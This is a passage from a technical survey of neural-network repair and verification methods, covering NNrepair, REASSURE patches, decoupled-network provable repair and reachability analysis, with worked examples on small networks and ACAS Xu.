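Cohen and Strichman chose which weights to change by trying one group at a time. *NNrepair* (Usman, Gopinath and colleagues, 2021) looks for the weights most likely to be at fault, in either the last layer or a hidden layer, and gives only those to the solver.

Labels don't specify what a hidden layer should output, so one repair method derives a target from the inputs that the network already classifies correctly. A decision tree, a simple model made of yes-or-no questions, learns which patterns of active and inactive nodes go with each class. When the network misclassifies an input, the method flags any node whose state differs from the pattern for the correct class. It then scores each weight that feeds a flagged node by how much more signal the weight carries on misclassified inputs than on correctly classified ones, and lets the solver change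 the weights with the highest scores.

In their small example, the input (1.5, 2) should belong to class 0, but a node that is off for every correct input of that class is on. The weight with the higher score is −1.5. With δ as the change, the node stays off if

5 + 2.75(−1.5 + δ) ≤ 0,

so δ must be about −0.32 or lower. They use −0.4, which corrects the input and keeps the answers on four others. For another wrong input, (0.6, 1), the hidden nodes already match those of a correctly classified neighbour, so the pattern gives no target. There they change a weight in the last layer from 1.5 to 1.6.

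For larger networks, Usman and colleagues solve a separate problem for each class and combine the resulting networks, for example by voting or by merging their weights. The best result was on a digit classifier. An attacker had poisoned its training data so that a white square in the corner of an image made it output "7". Repairing the last layer raised accuracy on images with the square from 10.4% to 55.9% and lowered accuracy on clean images by 3.1 percentage points. On a larger network for colour photographs, the best gain against the same kind of attack was 3.8 points. Ordinary accuracy never rose by more than 0.2 points. These figures come from whichever way of combining the networks did best on the test data, so they are somewhat optimistic.

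The solver's guarantee is weaker here than in the other methods. It ensures that a hidden layer produces the right pattern on the listed inputs, but that pattern only makes the right class likely. Combining the networks can also break the guarantee the solver gave for each one. Usman and colleagues could not simply list more inputs, because in the last layer this often left the constraints with no solution.

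### Small changes in weights and in behaviour

The smallest change in weights isn't always the smallest change in behaviour, as the small network showed. Majd, Zhou and colleagues (2021) warn in *Local Repair of Neural Networks Using Optimization* that such a change can also introduce new errors. They describe a classifier in which changing one weight from 0.01 to 0.02 corrects the output for (9, 0) but makes the output for (100, 20) wrong. The weights printed in their paper don't reproduce this, because neither input changes class, but the same effect occurs in a simpler classifier.

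Suppose a classifier outputs class A when the score s = 0.01x₁ − x₂ − 0.17 is positive and class B otherwise. At (9, 0), where A is right, the score is −0.08, so the output is wrong. Raising the weight 0.01 to 0.02 corrects this by making the score 0.01. But at (100, 1.5), where B is right, the same change raises the score from −0.67 to 0.33 and makes the output wrong. Raising the constant from −0.17 to −0.08 also brings the score at (9, 0) to 0.01. That change is nine times as large, but it raises the score by only 0.09 everywhere, so the output at (100, 1.5) stays correct. Changing a weight affects the score in proportion to the value the weight multiplies, and that value can be far larger on other inputs than on the ones being corrected.

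Majd and colleagues therefore include the network's original training error in the objective. They let only one layer's weights change and minimise the sum of the squared error on a sample of inputs and the largest weight change. The repaired network must satisfy the property on every sampled input the property covers. Each ReLU from the repaired layer onwards needs one binary variable per sample, which makes the problem a mixed-integer quadratic program. If only the last layer changes, the problem needs no binary variables and is much easier to solve.

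One test used a network with three hidden layers of 20 nodes that predicts the position of a robot arm's tip. The repair had to keep the predicted position out of a zone where a person might be working. Changing the third hidden layer gave smaller errors than changing the last layer, but with 500 samples it required 10,000 binary variables. In other cases, changing the last layer could not satisfy the property. Majd and colleagues also corrected two groups of wrong inputs in an ACAS Xu network, with changes of about 0.0001 and 0.001 to the last layer. The constraints cover only the sampled points, so neither test proves that the property holds between those points.

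*WARP* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies a quadratic program to transformers, the kind of network behind language models. It changes the layer just before the last, because the last layer of a text classifier with only a few classes has few weights to work with. The scores depend non-linearly on the weights being changed, so the method uses a linear approximation, solves the program, recomputes the approximation at the new weights and repeats. It also adds constraints requiring the answers on a second list of inputs to stay the same.

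On two text classifiers, Hsu and colleagues corrected every input on the repair list and kept every answer on the other list. They check the result on the actual network after the loop ends, so the guarantee for the listed inputs does not depend on the approximation. However, their method may briefly fine-tune the network before the repair, and it is then guaranteed to keep the fine-tuned network's answers, not the original network's. They also prove that small changes to the numbers entering the repaired layer cannot change the answer on a repaired input, but this gives little direct information about how many words an attacker could change without changing the answer.

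### Adding a patch instead of changing the weights

*Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (Fu and Li, 2021) presents REASSURE, a method that keeps every original weight and adds the output of a small extra network, called the patch, to the original network's output.

The patch applies to the linear region A that contains the input whose output is wrong. The state of each ReLU at that input corresponds to a linear inequality, and together these inequalities define A. A linear program then finds an affine function p that, when added to the original network f, gives only permitted outputs throughout A. The program minimizes the largest value of |p| on A.

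Adding p everywhere would disturb the rest of the network. REASSURE therefore builds a support network g, which equals 1 on A and falls to 0 just outside it. A parameter γ sets how steeply it falls. For a network with one output, the patch is

h = ReLU(p + Kg − K) − ReLU(−p + Kg − K),

where K is at least as large as |p| anywhere in the input domain. On A, where g = 1, this reduces to ReLU(p) − ReLU(−p), which is p. Where g = 0, neither ReLU receives a positive number, so h is zero.

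In the small network, the wrong input x = 3 lies in the region [1, 3], where the output is 2 − x. The correction must be at least 0.5 at x = 3, so p = 0.5 is a solution. With γ = 10, this patch fades out between x = 1 and x = 0.9 and has no effect below 0.9. Another solution is p = (x − 1)/4, which has the same largest change but only about half the average change. The linear program minimizes only the largest change, so it may return either.

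The method is sound on A because the output there is f + p, and the linear program chooses p so that this output is permitted. It is complete because a suitable p always exists. For example, p can cancel f on A and replace it with a constant permitted output. To prove locality, Fu and Li show that if γ is large enough, the patch falls to zero before it reaches any region that does not touch A, so the outputs there are unchanged. In a region that does touch A, the patch creates smaller linear regions. The outputs on their boundaries are permitted, and so are those in between, because the permitted outputs form a convex set. A neighbouring region that was correct therefore stays correct.

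The locality proof shows that a large enough γ exists but doesn't establish how large it must be, a question Fu and Li leave to future work. The repair has the smallest possible maximum change among repairs that keep the network linear on A, but a repair that makes the network nonlinear there might have a smaller one.

If two wrong regions touch, their patches would add up where they meet, so REASSURE first applies one region's correction to both regions and then adds the difference between the two corrections in the other region. This extends to any number of regions.

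On the watermark task, REASSURE removed all 100 watermarks and left accuracy at 96.8%, whereas the last-layer repairs of Goldberger and colleagues had reduced it to about 5%. Fu and Li also corrected 10 to 100 mistakes made by a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 256 nodes. Correcting 100 raised its test accuracy from 98.0% to 99.0%. The mistakes came from the test set of 10,000 images, so the 100 corrected images account for the whole gain. The patches were so local that they did little for other images the network misclassified.

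Each patch also adds parameters to the network, and their number grows with the number of network inputs multiplied by the number of inequalities that define the region. Fu and Li tested REASSURE on HCAS, a simplified version of ACAS Xu with three inputs and about 3,000 parameters. It repaired all 87 unsafe regions for one property in 2.5 seconds, and accuracy fell only from 97.9% to 97.8%. After Fu and Li removed redundant inequalities, the patches averaged 66 parameters each. Together, the 87 patches added about 5,700 parameters, nearly twice as many as the original network had.

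Image classifiers need much larger patches. The digit classifier has 784 inputs and 512 ReLUs, so a single patch could need around 400,000 weights before redundant inequalities are removed, more than the whole network has. For a version of the image classifier AlexNet with 60 million parameters, Fu and Li attached the patch to a late hidden layer instead of the input. This added 500,000 parameters on average, apparently for each image, about a thousandth of what a patch from the input would have needed. However, it made the repair local only in terms of that layer's values. Accuracy fell from 83.1% to 81.3% after 50 repairs.

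REASSURE must patch every unsafe region in the input set to enforce a whole property. *Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2024) objects that the input set may contain a very large number of regions when the data is high-dimensional.

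## How can a solver correct a whole region of inputs at once?

A repair can leave all the regions where they are and change the affine functions on them with one adjustment to the weights, whereas REASSURE patches unsafe regions one at a time. In an ordinary network, adjusting the weights can also move the regions. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) avoided this in *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation and its Application* by giving the network a second set of weights.

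### Two sets of weights

A decoupled network, first called a Masking Network, starts with two identical copies of the original network. One copy, the activation channel, runs normally and determines which ReLUs are on. The other, the value channel, computes the output. Each node in the value channel passes its input on unchanged, even if that input is negative, when the matching node in the activation channel is on, and outputs zero when the matching node is off.

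When the two channels have the same weights, the decoupled network computes the same function as the original. A repair changes weights only in the value channel. The activation channel receives nothing from the value channel, so each input still activates the same nodes and the linear regions do not move.

Take the small network again, y = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1), and change the inner bias from −1 to −1.25 in the value channel alone. The second node still switches on at x = 1, because the activation channel still uses −1. Above that point, the output is

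y = x − 2(x − 1.25) = 2.5 − x.

This falls to exactly −0.5 at x = 3, so the network now satisfies the property. At x = 1.1, the second value node receives −0.15 and passes it on, whereas an ordinary ReLU would output zero.

The repair makes the network discontinuous at x = 1. Its output is still x up to that point, but jumps from 1 to 1.5 immediately above it. An ordinary network with an inner bias of −1.25 would have no jump, because its turning point would move to x = 1.25.

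### Checking a region at its corners

Once the regions are fixed, checking a finite list of inputs is enough to cover the infinitely many inputs in a property. Sotoudeh and Thakur prove this for input sets with flat sides and for convex sets of permitted outputs, where every point on the line between two permitted outputs is also permitted. If only value weights change, the network gives a permitted output for every input in the set if and only if it does so at every corner of every linear region inside the set. They call these corners key points.

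Within a region, the network computes a single affine function. Every input in the region is a weighted average of the corners, so its output is the same weighted average of the corners' outputs. If the corners' outputs are all permitted, every average of them is permitted too, because the set of permitted outputs is convex. Conversely, if the region's function gives a forbidden output at a corner, it also gives forbidden outputs at nearby inputs inside the region.

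The small network has two regions, [0, 1] and [1, 3], so its four key points are 0, 1, 1 and 3. The point x = 1 counts twice because the two regions may give it different outputs after a repair. Let the inner value bias be −1 + δ. The outputs at both endpoints of [0, 1] don't depend on δ and are safe. On [1, 3], the output is 2 − x − 2δ, which must be at least −0.5. This requires δ ≤ 0.75 at x = 1 and δ ≤ −0.25 at x = 3. The whole property therefore holds exactly when δ ≤ −0.25, and the smallest sufficient change is the one above, from −1 to −1.25.

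Satisfying the property at the corners of the input set does not guarantee that it holds throughout the set. If the property were y ≤ 0.9, the original network would satisfy it at x = 0 and x = 3 but violate it at x = 1. Checking the corners of the regions would also be insufficient if the regions could move. Suppose the property is y ≤ 1.1 and the ordinary network has an inner bias of −1.25. Its outputs at the old corners 0, 1 and 3 are 0, 1 and −0.5, which are all permitted, but between those corners the output rises to 1.25.

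The theorem requires the set of acceptable outputs to be convex, which excludes properties that accept more than one advisory. "The lowest score must be the one for weak left" describes a convex set, but properties φ₈ and φ₃ of ACAS Xu, which accept two and four advisories respectively, do not. To use the theorem for these properties, an engineer has to decide in advance which of the acceptable advisories the network should give in each region.

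To find the regions in a two-dimensional slice of the input space, Sotoudeh and Thakur start with the whole slice as one polygon and go through the network layer by layer. Whenever a node's input is positive at some corners of a polygon and negative at others, they cut the polygon along the line where that input is zero. For each of eight slices of an ACAS Xu network's input space, this took 10 to 13 seconds and produced about 31,000 to 39,000 regions.

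### From Max-SMT to a sweep along a line

Sotoudeh and Thakur describe a desired patch as a list of input regions, each with its permitted outputs. Some entries cover regions where the advice should change, and others cover regions where it should stay the same. Every key point in every entry contributes a constraint, and the Max-SMT solver looks for value weights that satisfy as many constraints as possible. Fixing the regions removes the branching in the ReLUs, and using key points removes the "for every x" quantifier. The constraints would still contain products of unknown weights from different layers, so Sotoudeh and Thakur let only one node change at a time.

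Their worked example has two inputs, three hidden nodes and two classes, and the class with the higher output wins. At the key point (3, 0.5), the outputs are 3.5 and −2.5. If δ₁, δ₂ and δ₃ are the changes to the second hidden node's two weights and its bias, the outputs become

3.5 + 3δ₁ + 0.5δ₂ + δ₃ and −2.5 − 3δ₁ − 0.5δ₂ − δ₃.

This point should stay in the first class, so the constraint is 3δ₁ + 0.5δ₂ + δ₃ ≥ −3. This constraint and those from all the other key points are linear.

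Sotoudeh and Thakur report in *Correcting Deep Neural Networks with Small, Generalizing Patches* that Z3, a general solver, was very slow when they let it change several weights in a layer, even though the constraints were linear. A single slice often has well over 30,000 key points, and to find the largest set of constraints that can hold together, the solver has to search through combinations of constraints to give up.

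They therefore change one weight at a time, which turns every constraint into an interval. If only δ₁ can change in the example above, the constraint is δ₁ ≥ −1. The best change lies in as many intervals as possible. To find it, the program sorts the endpoints of all the intervals and goes through them in order, adding one to a counter where an interval begins and subtracting one where an interval ends. The counter is highest where the most constraints hold. For n constraints, this takes time proportional to n log n, nearly all of it for sorting. If several changes are equally good, the program chooses the smallest.

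The program does this for every weight in a layer, makes the best single change it found, and starts again. The number of satisfied constraints rises with every step, so the process must stop. It may stop too early, when no single change helps but two together would.

It also treats all constraints as equally important, including the ones that express safety. Suppose the small network must satisfy y ≥ −0.5 at x = 3, stay within 0.2 of its old output at x = 1.5, and stay within 0.6 of its old output at x = 2. With δ as the change to the inner value bias, the intervals are

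δ ≤ −0.25, −0.1 ≤ δ ≤ 0.1 and −0.3 ≤ δ ≤ 0.3.

No value of δ lies in all three, but −0.25 and zero each lie in two. The sweep would select zero because it is the smaller change, and this would leave the network unsafe. A Max-SMT solver with the safety property as a hard constraint would return −0.25.

### Three patches for ACAS Xu

Sotoudeh and Thakur tried the greedy method on an ACAS Xu network. They plotted the network's advice as the intruder's distance and angle varied, with the intruder's heading and both speeds fixed, and picked three features that looked wrong. "Pockets" are small areas of strong turns inside areas of weak turns. "Bands" refers to a strip behind and to the left of the aircraft where the network advises a weak left turn, towards the intruder. "Symmetry" refers to the boundary between strong left and strong right, which they wanted to lower until it was symmetrical.

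Each patch changed five of the network's roughly 13,000 weights. Each was also checked on a second slice, where both aircraft fly 50 kilometres per hour faster. The program had not used that slice to choose the weights.

| Patch | Constraints met, patched slice | Constraints met, faster slice | Average seconds per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pockets | 99.6% → 99.994% | 99.3% → 99.7% | 23.6 |
| Bands | 99.6% → 99.98% | 99.7% → 99.8% | 15.9 |
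| Symmetry | 88.5% → 97.0% | 88.9% → 95.6% | 4.7 |

The starting figures are high because most of the constraints protect advice that was already acceptable, so the share of unmet constraints is more informative. On the patched slice, that share fell by more than nine tenths for Pockets and Bands and by about three quarters for Symmetry. On the faster slice, it fell by more than half for Pockets and Symmetry and by roughly a third for Bands. Changing five weights chosen on one slice therefore also helped on a neighbouring one, though less.

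None of the three patches met every constraint, so none guarantees the desired advice even on the slice it was made for. The percentages count key points, and a tiny region can have as many corners as a large one, so a patch that meets 99.994% of the constraints may not give the desired advice over that share of the area.

The Symmetry patch also did some damage on the faster slice, where the advice in a small area changed from "weak left" to "strong right", a turn in the opposite direction. No constraint covered that slice, so nothing in the method prevented this.

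### A linear program for a whole layer

Unlike the Max-SMT approach, *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) requires every constraint to hold. This makes the search easier because the solver does not have to decide which constraints to give up. The problem becomes a linear program that covers all the value weights in a layer at once.

The constraints are linear because, at a given key point, the activation channel has already settled the state of every ReLU. Each ReLU in the value channel then amounts to multiplying by one or by zero. If only one layer's value weights change, everything before and after that layer is constant, and the output at the key point is

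old output + J·Δ,

where Δ lists the changes to the weights and J lists how strongly each of them affects the output. For an ordinary network this formula is only an approximation that holds for small changes. For a decoupled network it is exact for changes of any size.

In the small network, the first layer has two weights and two biases. The property requires

3δ₁ + δ₂ − 6δ₃ − 2δ₄ ≥ 0.5

at x = 3, where δ₁ and δ₂ are the changes to the first node's weight and bias, and δ₃ and δ₄ are the changes to the second node's. The smallest total change uses only δ₃, which has the largest coefficient, and lowers the second node's weight from 1 to 11/12. The constraints at the other three key points then hold as well. The output on [1, 3] becomes 2 − 5x/6, so the jump at x = 1 is from 1 to about 1.17, a third of the jump that the change of bias caused.

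If the linear program has a solution, the repaired network satisfies the property on the whole input set, and no smaller change to that layer's value weights would work. The size of a change can again be measured as the largest single change or the sum of the changes. If the program has no solution, no change to that layer's value weights can satisfy the property, and the user can try another layer. Fine-tuning cannot prove that a repair is impossible, because a failed run may only mean that the settings were wrong.

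When the property covers a finite list of inputs, the network doesn't have to use ReLUs. For a smooth function such as tanh, the value node uses the tangent to the curve at the activation node's input. The output still depends linearly on the changes, but the network has no linear regions, so the key-point theorem doesn't apply.

### Experiments with provable repair

Sotoudeh and Thakur first corrected a network's classifications of a finite list of images. The network was a version of SqueezeNet, an image classifier with about 728,000 parameters, and it recognised nine classes with 93.6% accuracy. Its accuracy was only 18.6% on 752 photographs from a collection that modern classifiers often get wrong. The researchers repaired each of ten layers separately and compared the results with fine-tuning. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the network lost on ordinary images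 after each method.

| Images to correct | Best layer | Worst layer | Fine-tuning, better of two settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.6 | 39.0 | 8.2 |
| 200 | 1.1 | 40.8 | 9.6 |
| 400 | 5.1 | 51.4 | 11.1 |
| 752 | 5.3 | 58.8 | 13.4 |

Every repair corrected every image on its list, as the theory guarantees. For the full list, the solver found a repair in seven of the ten layers, proved that two others had none, and ran out of time on the remaining one. The best of the seven repairs took eight and a half minutes, while fine-tuning took more than an hour.

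The choice of layer mattered far more than the choice between a solver and fine-tuning. Each repair was the smallest possible in its layer, yet some reduced the network's accuracy by more than half. The later layers were consistently safer to change. Sotoudeh and Thakur picked the best layer using the same 500 or so images on which they report the loss, so the figures for that layer are slightly too favorable.

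The second experiment repaired a three-layer classifier on lines of images running from clean to foggy digits. With 100 lines, there were 16,024 key points. Repairing the middle layer took eleven minutes, lowered accuracy on clean digits by 2.4 points, and raised accuracy on other foggy digits from 19.5% to 62.4%. Repairing the last layer took 18 seconds, lowered accuracy on clean digits by 5.9 points, and raised accuracy on other foggy digits to 65.5%.

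Fine-tuning with the better of two learning rates took less than two seconds, lowered accuracy on clean digits by 3.2 points and reached 79.5% accuracy on foggy ones. It did better than the linear program on test images alone. With the other learning rate, it lost 31.4 points on clean digits, and in a run with 50 lines it got stuck at an accuracy close to guessing. The linear program has no learning rate, and it was the only method that guaranteed the right label along each entire line.

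The third experiment concerned φ₈ and the ACAS Xu network that violates it. φ₈ accepts either of two advisories, so Sotoudeh and Thakur made it stricter by requiring, at each key point, whichever of the two the original network had preferred. The theorem applies only if this gives all the corners of a region the same target. Suppose three advisories score 0, 10 and 1 at one corner and 10, 0 and 1 at another. The lowest score wins, so the first advisory wins at one corner and the second at the other. Halfway between the corners, the scores are 5, 5 and 1, and the third advisory wins, although φ₈ may forbid it.

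Ten two-dimensional slices gave more than 150,000 key points. The repair took 21 seconds, including seven for the linear program. The solver found a solution for the last layer and proved that no change to any other layer would meet the stricter requirement. Such a change might still meet φ₈ itself.

The repaired network kept the right answer on all 5,466 test points that the original got right. It also corrected 5,176 of another 5,466 points outside the ten slices where the original violated φ₈. The other 290 remain counterexamples, so the network as a whole still violates φ₈.

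Ordinary fine-tuning did badly here, but Sotoudeh and Thakur also tried a gentler version that changes one layer, penalises large changes and stops early. Applied to either of the last two layers, it corrected all 5,466 counterexamples outside the slices in less than three seconds, and broke fewer than 1% of the points that had been right. On the slices, it did worse than the original network, making between 10 and 50 errors at the sampled points, depending on the layer and settings, compared with three before. It was better than the linear program at correcting the same fault elsewhere, but worse on the slices, where the linear program's guarantee applies.

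### What the guarantee costs

The greatest limitation is the number of dimensions. Sotoudeh and Thakur could find the linear regions of large networks along lines and of medium-sized networks on two-dimensional slices, but φ₈ covers a five-dimensional set. They cite theoretical work suggesting that the number of regions in an n-dimensional set grows roughly as mⁿ, where m is the number of nodes. For 300 nodes, m² is 90,000 and m⁵ is more than two trillion. A two-dimensional slice has no volume in five dimensions, so repairing a thousand slices would still leave almost all of the input set without a guarantee.

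Tao and colleagues used a linear program to repair a classifier that was supposed to recognise five foggy images of the digit 8. Each image came in seven rotated versions, and the classifier had to correctly label the whole set of possible blends of the seven. The linear program could only handle two-dimensional pieces of these sets. They gave it 3,187 linear regions with 12,394 distinct corners, and the repair took a little over an hour. The repaired classifier labelled every point on those pieces correctly but still made mistakes elsewhere in the sets.

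Large networks are hard to repair this way even when there are few inputs to correct. The linear program has an unknown for every weight in the layer, and each key point adds at least one constraint, usually one for every rival class. When Tao and colleagues tried to correct 50 images on ResNet152 (60 million parameters) and VGG19 (144 million), their implementation of the method ran out of memory.

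The linear program can also fail when a repair exists. Tao and colleagues give an example with three inputs in the same linear region, 2.5, 3 and 3.5, whose outputs must be at most 0.4, at least 0.5 and at most 0.5 respectively. The output must rise by at least 0.1 between the first two inputs. Because it is linear in this region, it must rise by the same amount again by the third input, reaching at least 0.6, which is above the limit of 0.5. A network with a bend near x = 3 could satisfy all three constraints, but repairing a decoupled network cannot add a bend because its linear regions are fixed, no matter which layer or layers are changed.

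Fu and Li object that the changes are not local. A changed value weight affects every input for which its node is on, however far that input is from the fault. In the small network, the new inner bias raises the output by 0.5 throughout the region [1, 3], although only the inputs above 2.5 were unsafe. They also object to the jumps at the boundaries between regions, where a very small change in a controller's measurements can cause a sudden change in its output.

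The jumps also make it hard to remove the second set of weights. An ordinary ReLU network computes a continuous function, so it cannot reproduce a decoupled network whose output jumps. Sotoudeh and Thakur left to future work the problem of converting a decoupled network back to an ordinary one that still satisfies the property. Tao and colleagues later developed a method that keeps the original architecture throughout.

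Running both channels in full doubles the computation, but this is rarely necessary because the channels are identical up to the layer that changed. Only that layer needs a second copy of its weights in memory. If a single weight changed just before the last ReLUs, as in two of the three ACAS Xu patches, the extra work is at most one multiplication and one addition.

A repair to the last layer avoids the second channel. No ReLU comes after that layer, so its weights don't affect the regions, and an ordinary network can take the new values directly without any jumps. The repair of φ₈ on ten slices was a last-layer repair.

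## How does reachability analysis find every unsafe input?

Reachability analysis passes the property's whole input set through the network layer by layer and records which inputs lead to which outputs, so it can trace forbidden outputs back to the inputs that cause them. Sotoudeh and Thakur instead had to list every linear region in the part of the input space they repaired, and could do this only along lines and on two-dimensional slices.

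### The exact algorithm

Yang and colleagues describe a ReLU network's computation as a series of operations on convex sets with flat sides. At each layer, the algorithm applies the affine map given by the weights and biases, then goes through the nodes one at a time. If a node's input is never negative on the set, the ReLU leaves the set unchanged. If the input is negative everywhere, the ReLU sets that coordinate to zero, which flattens the set. If the input is positive in some places and negative in others, the algorithm cuts the set in two where the input is zero and handles each part separately. Every resulting set goes on to the next node or, after the last node, to the next layer.

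In the small network y = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1), the first layer turns x into the pair (x, x − 1). The input set [0, 3] becomes a line segment from (0, −1) to (3, 2). The node that receives x changes nothing, because x is never negative. The node that receives x − 1 has inputs from −1 to 2, so the algorithm cuts the segment at (1, 0), where that input is zero. On the left piece, the ReLU sets the second coordinate to zero, which gives the segment from (0, 0) to (1, 0). The right piece, from (1, 0) to (3, 2), stays the same. The output layer turns the left piece into [0, 1] and the right piece into [−1, 1].

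Only the right-hand piece contains forbidden outputs, those below −0.5, and the algorithm traces them back to the inputs that cause them.

The algorithm can trace unsafe outputs back to their inputs because no ReLU changes state within a piece. Each final piece is the image of a linear region, or part of one, under a single affine function, so a linear inequality on the outputs becomes a linear inequality on the inputs. On the right-hand piece, for example, y = 2 − x, so y < −0.5 becomes x > 2.5. This works even when the network has no inverse, as is often the case. Here the output 0.5 comes from both x = 0.5 and x = 1.5, but these inputs belong to different pieces, and each piece has its own function.

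The procedure can also handle every shape it produces. *Reachable Set Computation and Safety Verification for Neural Networks with ReLU Activations* (2017) proved that if the input set is a union of polyhedra (sets with flat sides), then every layer's output set is also a union of polyhedra.

### The number of pieces

Each node can double the number of pieces, so n ReLUs can produce up to 2ⁿ pieces. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, so its upper limit is a 91-digit number. The actual number is far smaller because most nodes do not cut most pieces. *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) reports that a parallel program can feasibly find all the regions of networks with thousands of neurons, but that most modern networks have at least ten times as many neurons.

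The size of the input set also affects how long repair takes. Yang and colleagues repaired 33 of the unsafe ACAS Xu networks in about a minute each on average. The other two have properties that cover large input sets, and their repairs took 7,173 and 3,635 seconds. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to the exact analysis.

They call computing the unsafe set NP-complete, but that term describes the easier problem of deciding whether any unsafe input exists. Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* that finding the whole set is #P-hard. #P is the class of problems that involve counting solutions, which can be hard even when finding one solution is easy.

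### Bounding the outputs instead

Over-approximation avoids the splitting by computing a set larger than the exact one. Interval bounds are so loose that they fail to certify even the repaired small network, with w = −1.75. They give a lower bound of −3.5 on its output, although the true minimum is −0.5.

A better method encloses each ReLU between straight lines, which preserves some of the connection between a node's output and the network's input. Let b = ReLU(x − 1), with x between 0 and 3. The line joining the two ends of the ReLU's graph lies on or above the graph, so b ≤ 2x/3. From below, b ≥ 0 and b ≥ x − 1. The three lines form a triangle around the graph. Using the triangle in place of the ReLU gives, for negative w,

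y = x + wb ≥ x + 2wx/3.

For w = −1.75, the right-hand side is −x/6, which never falls below −0.5 on the input set. The triangle therefore proves that the repaired network is safe, without any splitting.

The triangle is still loose in the middle of the range. At x = 1, the original network outputs 1, but the triangle allows any output down to −1/3. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) warns that relaxing every undecided ReLU tends to give overly conservative results. Its algorithm relaxes the undecided ReLUs estimated to matter least and treats the rest exactly.

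The verification tool NNV offers a similar choice between exact, approximate and relaxed settings (*Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, 2026). In the relaxed setting, a parameter controls how many bounds NNV computes with linear programs and how many it estimates more crudely. Approximate bounds take little time on small networks. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) reports average times per ACAS Xu network of 5.9 seconds for NNV, 3.1 seconds for α-CROWN and 0.16 seconds for CORA.

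### Discarding the safe pieces early

Over-approximation can quickly show that a piece is safe, but it cannot identify exactly which inputs are unsafe. Yang and colleagues therefore use it to filter out the pieces it shows to be safe, then run the exact algorithm on the rest.

Their program stores each piece by its corners. To decide whether to cut a piece, it needs the lowest and highest input that a node receives there. It can find both by comparing the node's input at the corners, because an affine function always reaches its extremes at corners. If the program stored the piece as inequalities, it would have to solve linear programs to find these values.

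Cutting a piece creates a new corner wherever the cut crosses an edge, so the program also has to keep track of which corners are joined by edges. In *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices*, Yang, Tran and colleagues (2020) recorded this with a lattice of all the faces of a piece, from corners and edges upwards. The later method keeps only a table of which corners lie on which facets, the flat sides of the piece. The program can find the edges from this table because, in a cube for example, two corners share an edge exactly when they have two facets in common. An affine map moves the corners but leaves the table unchanged.

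Storing corners suits networks with few inputs. A box has 32 corners in five dimensions and 512 in nine, but a box around an image of 784 pixels has 2⁷⁸⁴. *Vertex-based reachability analysis for verifying ReLU deep neural networks* (Zago, Camponogara and Antonelo, 2023) also works from corners and reports better results on ACAS Xu than earlier reachability methods.

The filter's relaxation must also work with corners. A relaxed ReLU gives each corner a lowest and a highest possible value, so listing every resulting corner would double the number of corners at each relaxed node. Yang and colleagues avoid this with a representation called V-zono, which encloses the ReLU in a parallelogram instead of a triangle. In the small network, b then lies between 2(x − 1)/3 and 2x/3. These bounds are 2/3 apart at every x, so a single vector can describe the gap for all the corners.

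Written as pairs (ReLU(x), b), the relaxed set consists of two base corners, (0, −1/3) and (3, 5/3), plus or minus the vector (0, 1/3). In general, m base corners and k vectors represent m·2ᵏ points. To find the lowest output, the program computes the output at each base corner and subtracts the most that each vector can contribute. Here the base corners give 2/3 and −1/3, and the vector contributes up to 2/3, so the lowest output is −1 and the highest is 4/3. The triangle would give the exact highest output, 1. The parallelogram is looser, but the program doesn't have to solve linear programs or list every corner.

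The program applies the filter to each piece before every layer. If the bounds show that the piece cannot lead to a forbidden output, the program discards it. Otherwise it computes the layer exactly and follows one of the resulting pieces to the output before starting the next. This depth-first search saves memory because the program never holds all the pieces of a layer at once. For the small network with w = −1.75, the filter's lower bound is exactly −0.5, so the program can stop before cutting anything. With w = −2, the bound is −1 and the program has to continue. In the worst case, the program still has to process 2ⁿ pieces.

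Yang and colleagues measured the savings on controllers that land a simulated rocket on a barge, each with nine inputs and 100 ReLUs. Over 15 repairs, the reachability analysis ran on average 4.7 times as fast as their earlier exact method, with a range of 3.3 to 6.8. Peak memory fell by an average of 64.5%, from 36–49 GB to 13–17 GB. They describe the results as a fivefold gain in speed and a twofold saving in memory, although the memory figures are closer to threefold.

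They found that the filter made no clear difference on 11 collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each. The slowest case took 61.6 seconds with the filter and 56.8 without. They explain that the analysis was so quick that other overheads hid any gain. The rocket controllers have a third as many ReLUs, but each repair still needed 2 to 17 minutes of analysis with the filter. A likely reason is that their input sets have nine dimensions.

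*Safety Verification and Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, by Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues, presents Veritex, a tool that implements the methods. Veritex computes a network's exact reachable set and exact unsafe input set, then uses them to retrain the network.

### What other verifiers return

SMT-based verifiers such as Reluplex either prove the property or return a counterexample, usually just one. Many newer verifiers use branch and bound, which splits the problem into parts and bounds the outputs of each. According to *Closing the Loop* (2026), these verifiers also stop once any part yields a counterexample.

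One counterexample is a poor guide to repair, as the retraining example showed. The counterexample x = 2.6 doesn't show whether the unsafe set is tiny or covers half the input set, or whether there are other unsafe areas. Excluding 2.6 and running the solver again doesn't help much, because it may return 2.6001. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (2023) also points out that a yes-or-no answer can hide information about how safe a network is.

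A program can still map the unsafe set with a yes-or-no verifier by calling it many times. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) gives an algorithm that halves the input set and uses the verifier to check each half for unsafe inputs and for safe ones. It keeps halving only the parts that contain both. For the small network, the first cut shows that [0, 1.5] is safe, the second that [1.5, 2.25] is safe, and the third that [2.625, 3] is entirely unsafe. Only the part between 2.25 and 2.625 is still undecided.

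The unsafe share of the input set, which the paper calls the violation rate, must therefore be between 12.5% and 25%. The true rate is 16.7%. Each further cut halves the width of this range, because the boundary at 2.5 always falls inside a single part. With five inputs, the boundary is a four-dimensional surface that passes through many parts, and the algorithm has to keep splitting all of them.

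### Approximating the unsafe set

Recent work mostly gives up the exact set and computes an inner set, whose inputs are all unsafe, or an outer set, which contains every unsafe input. Linear bounds can supply both. For the small network, the triangle gives

−x/3 ≤ y ≤ 2 − x.

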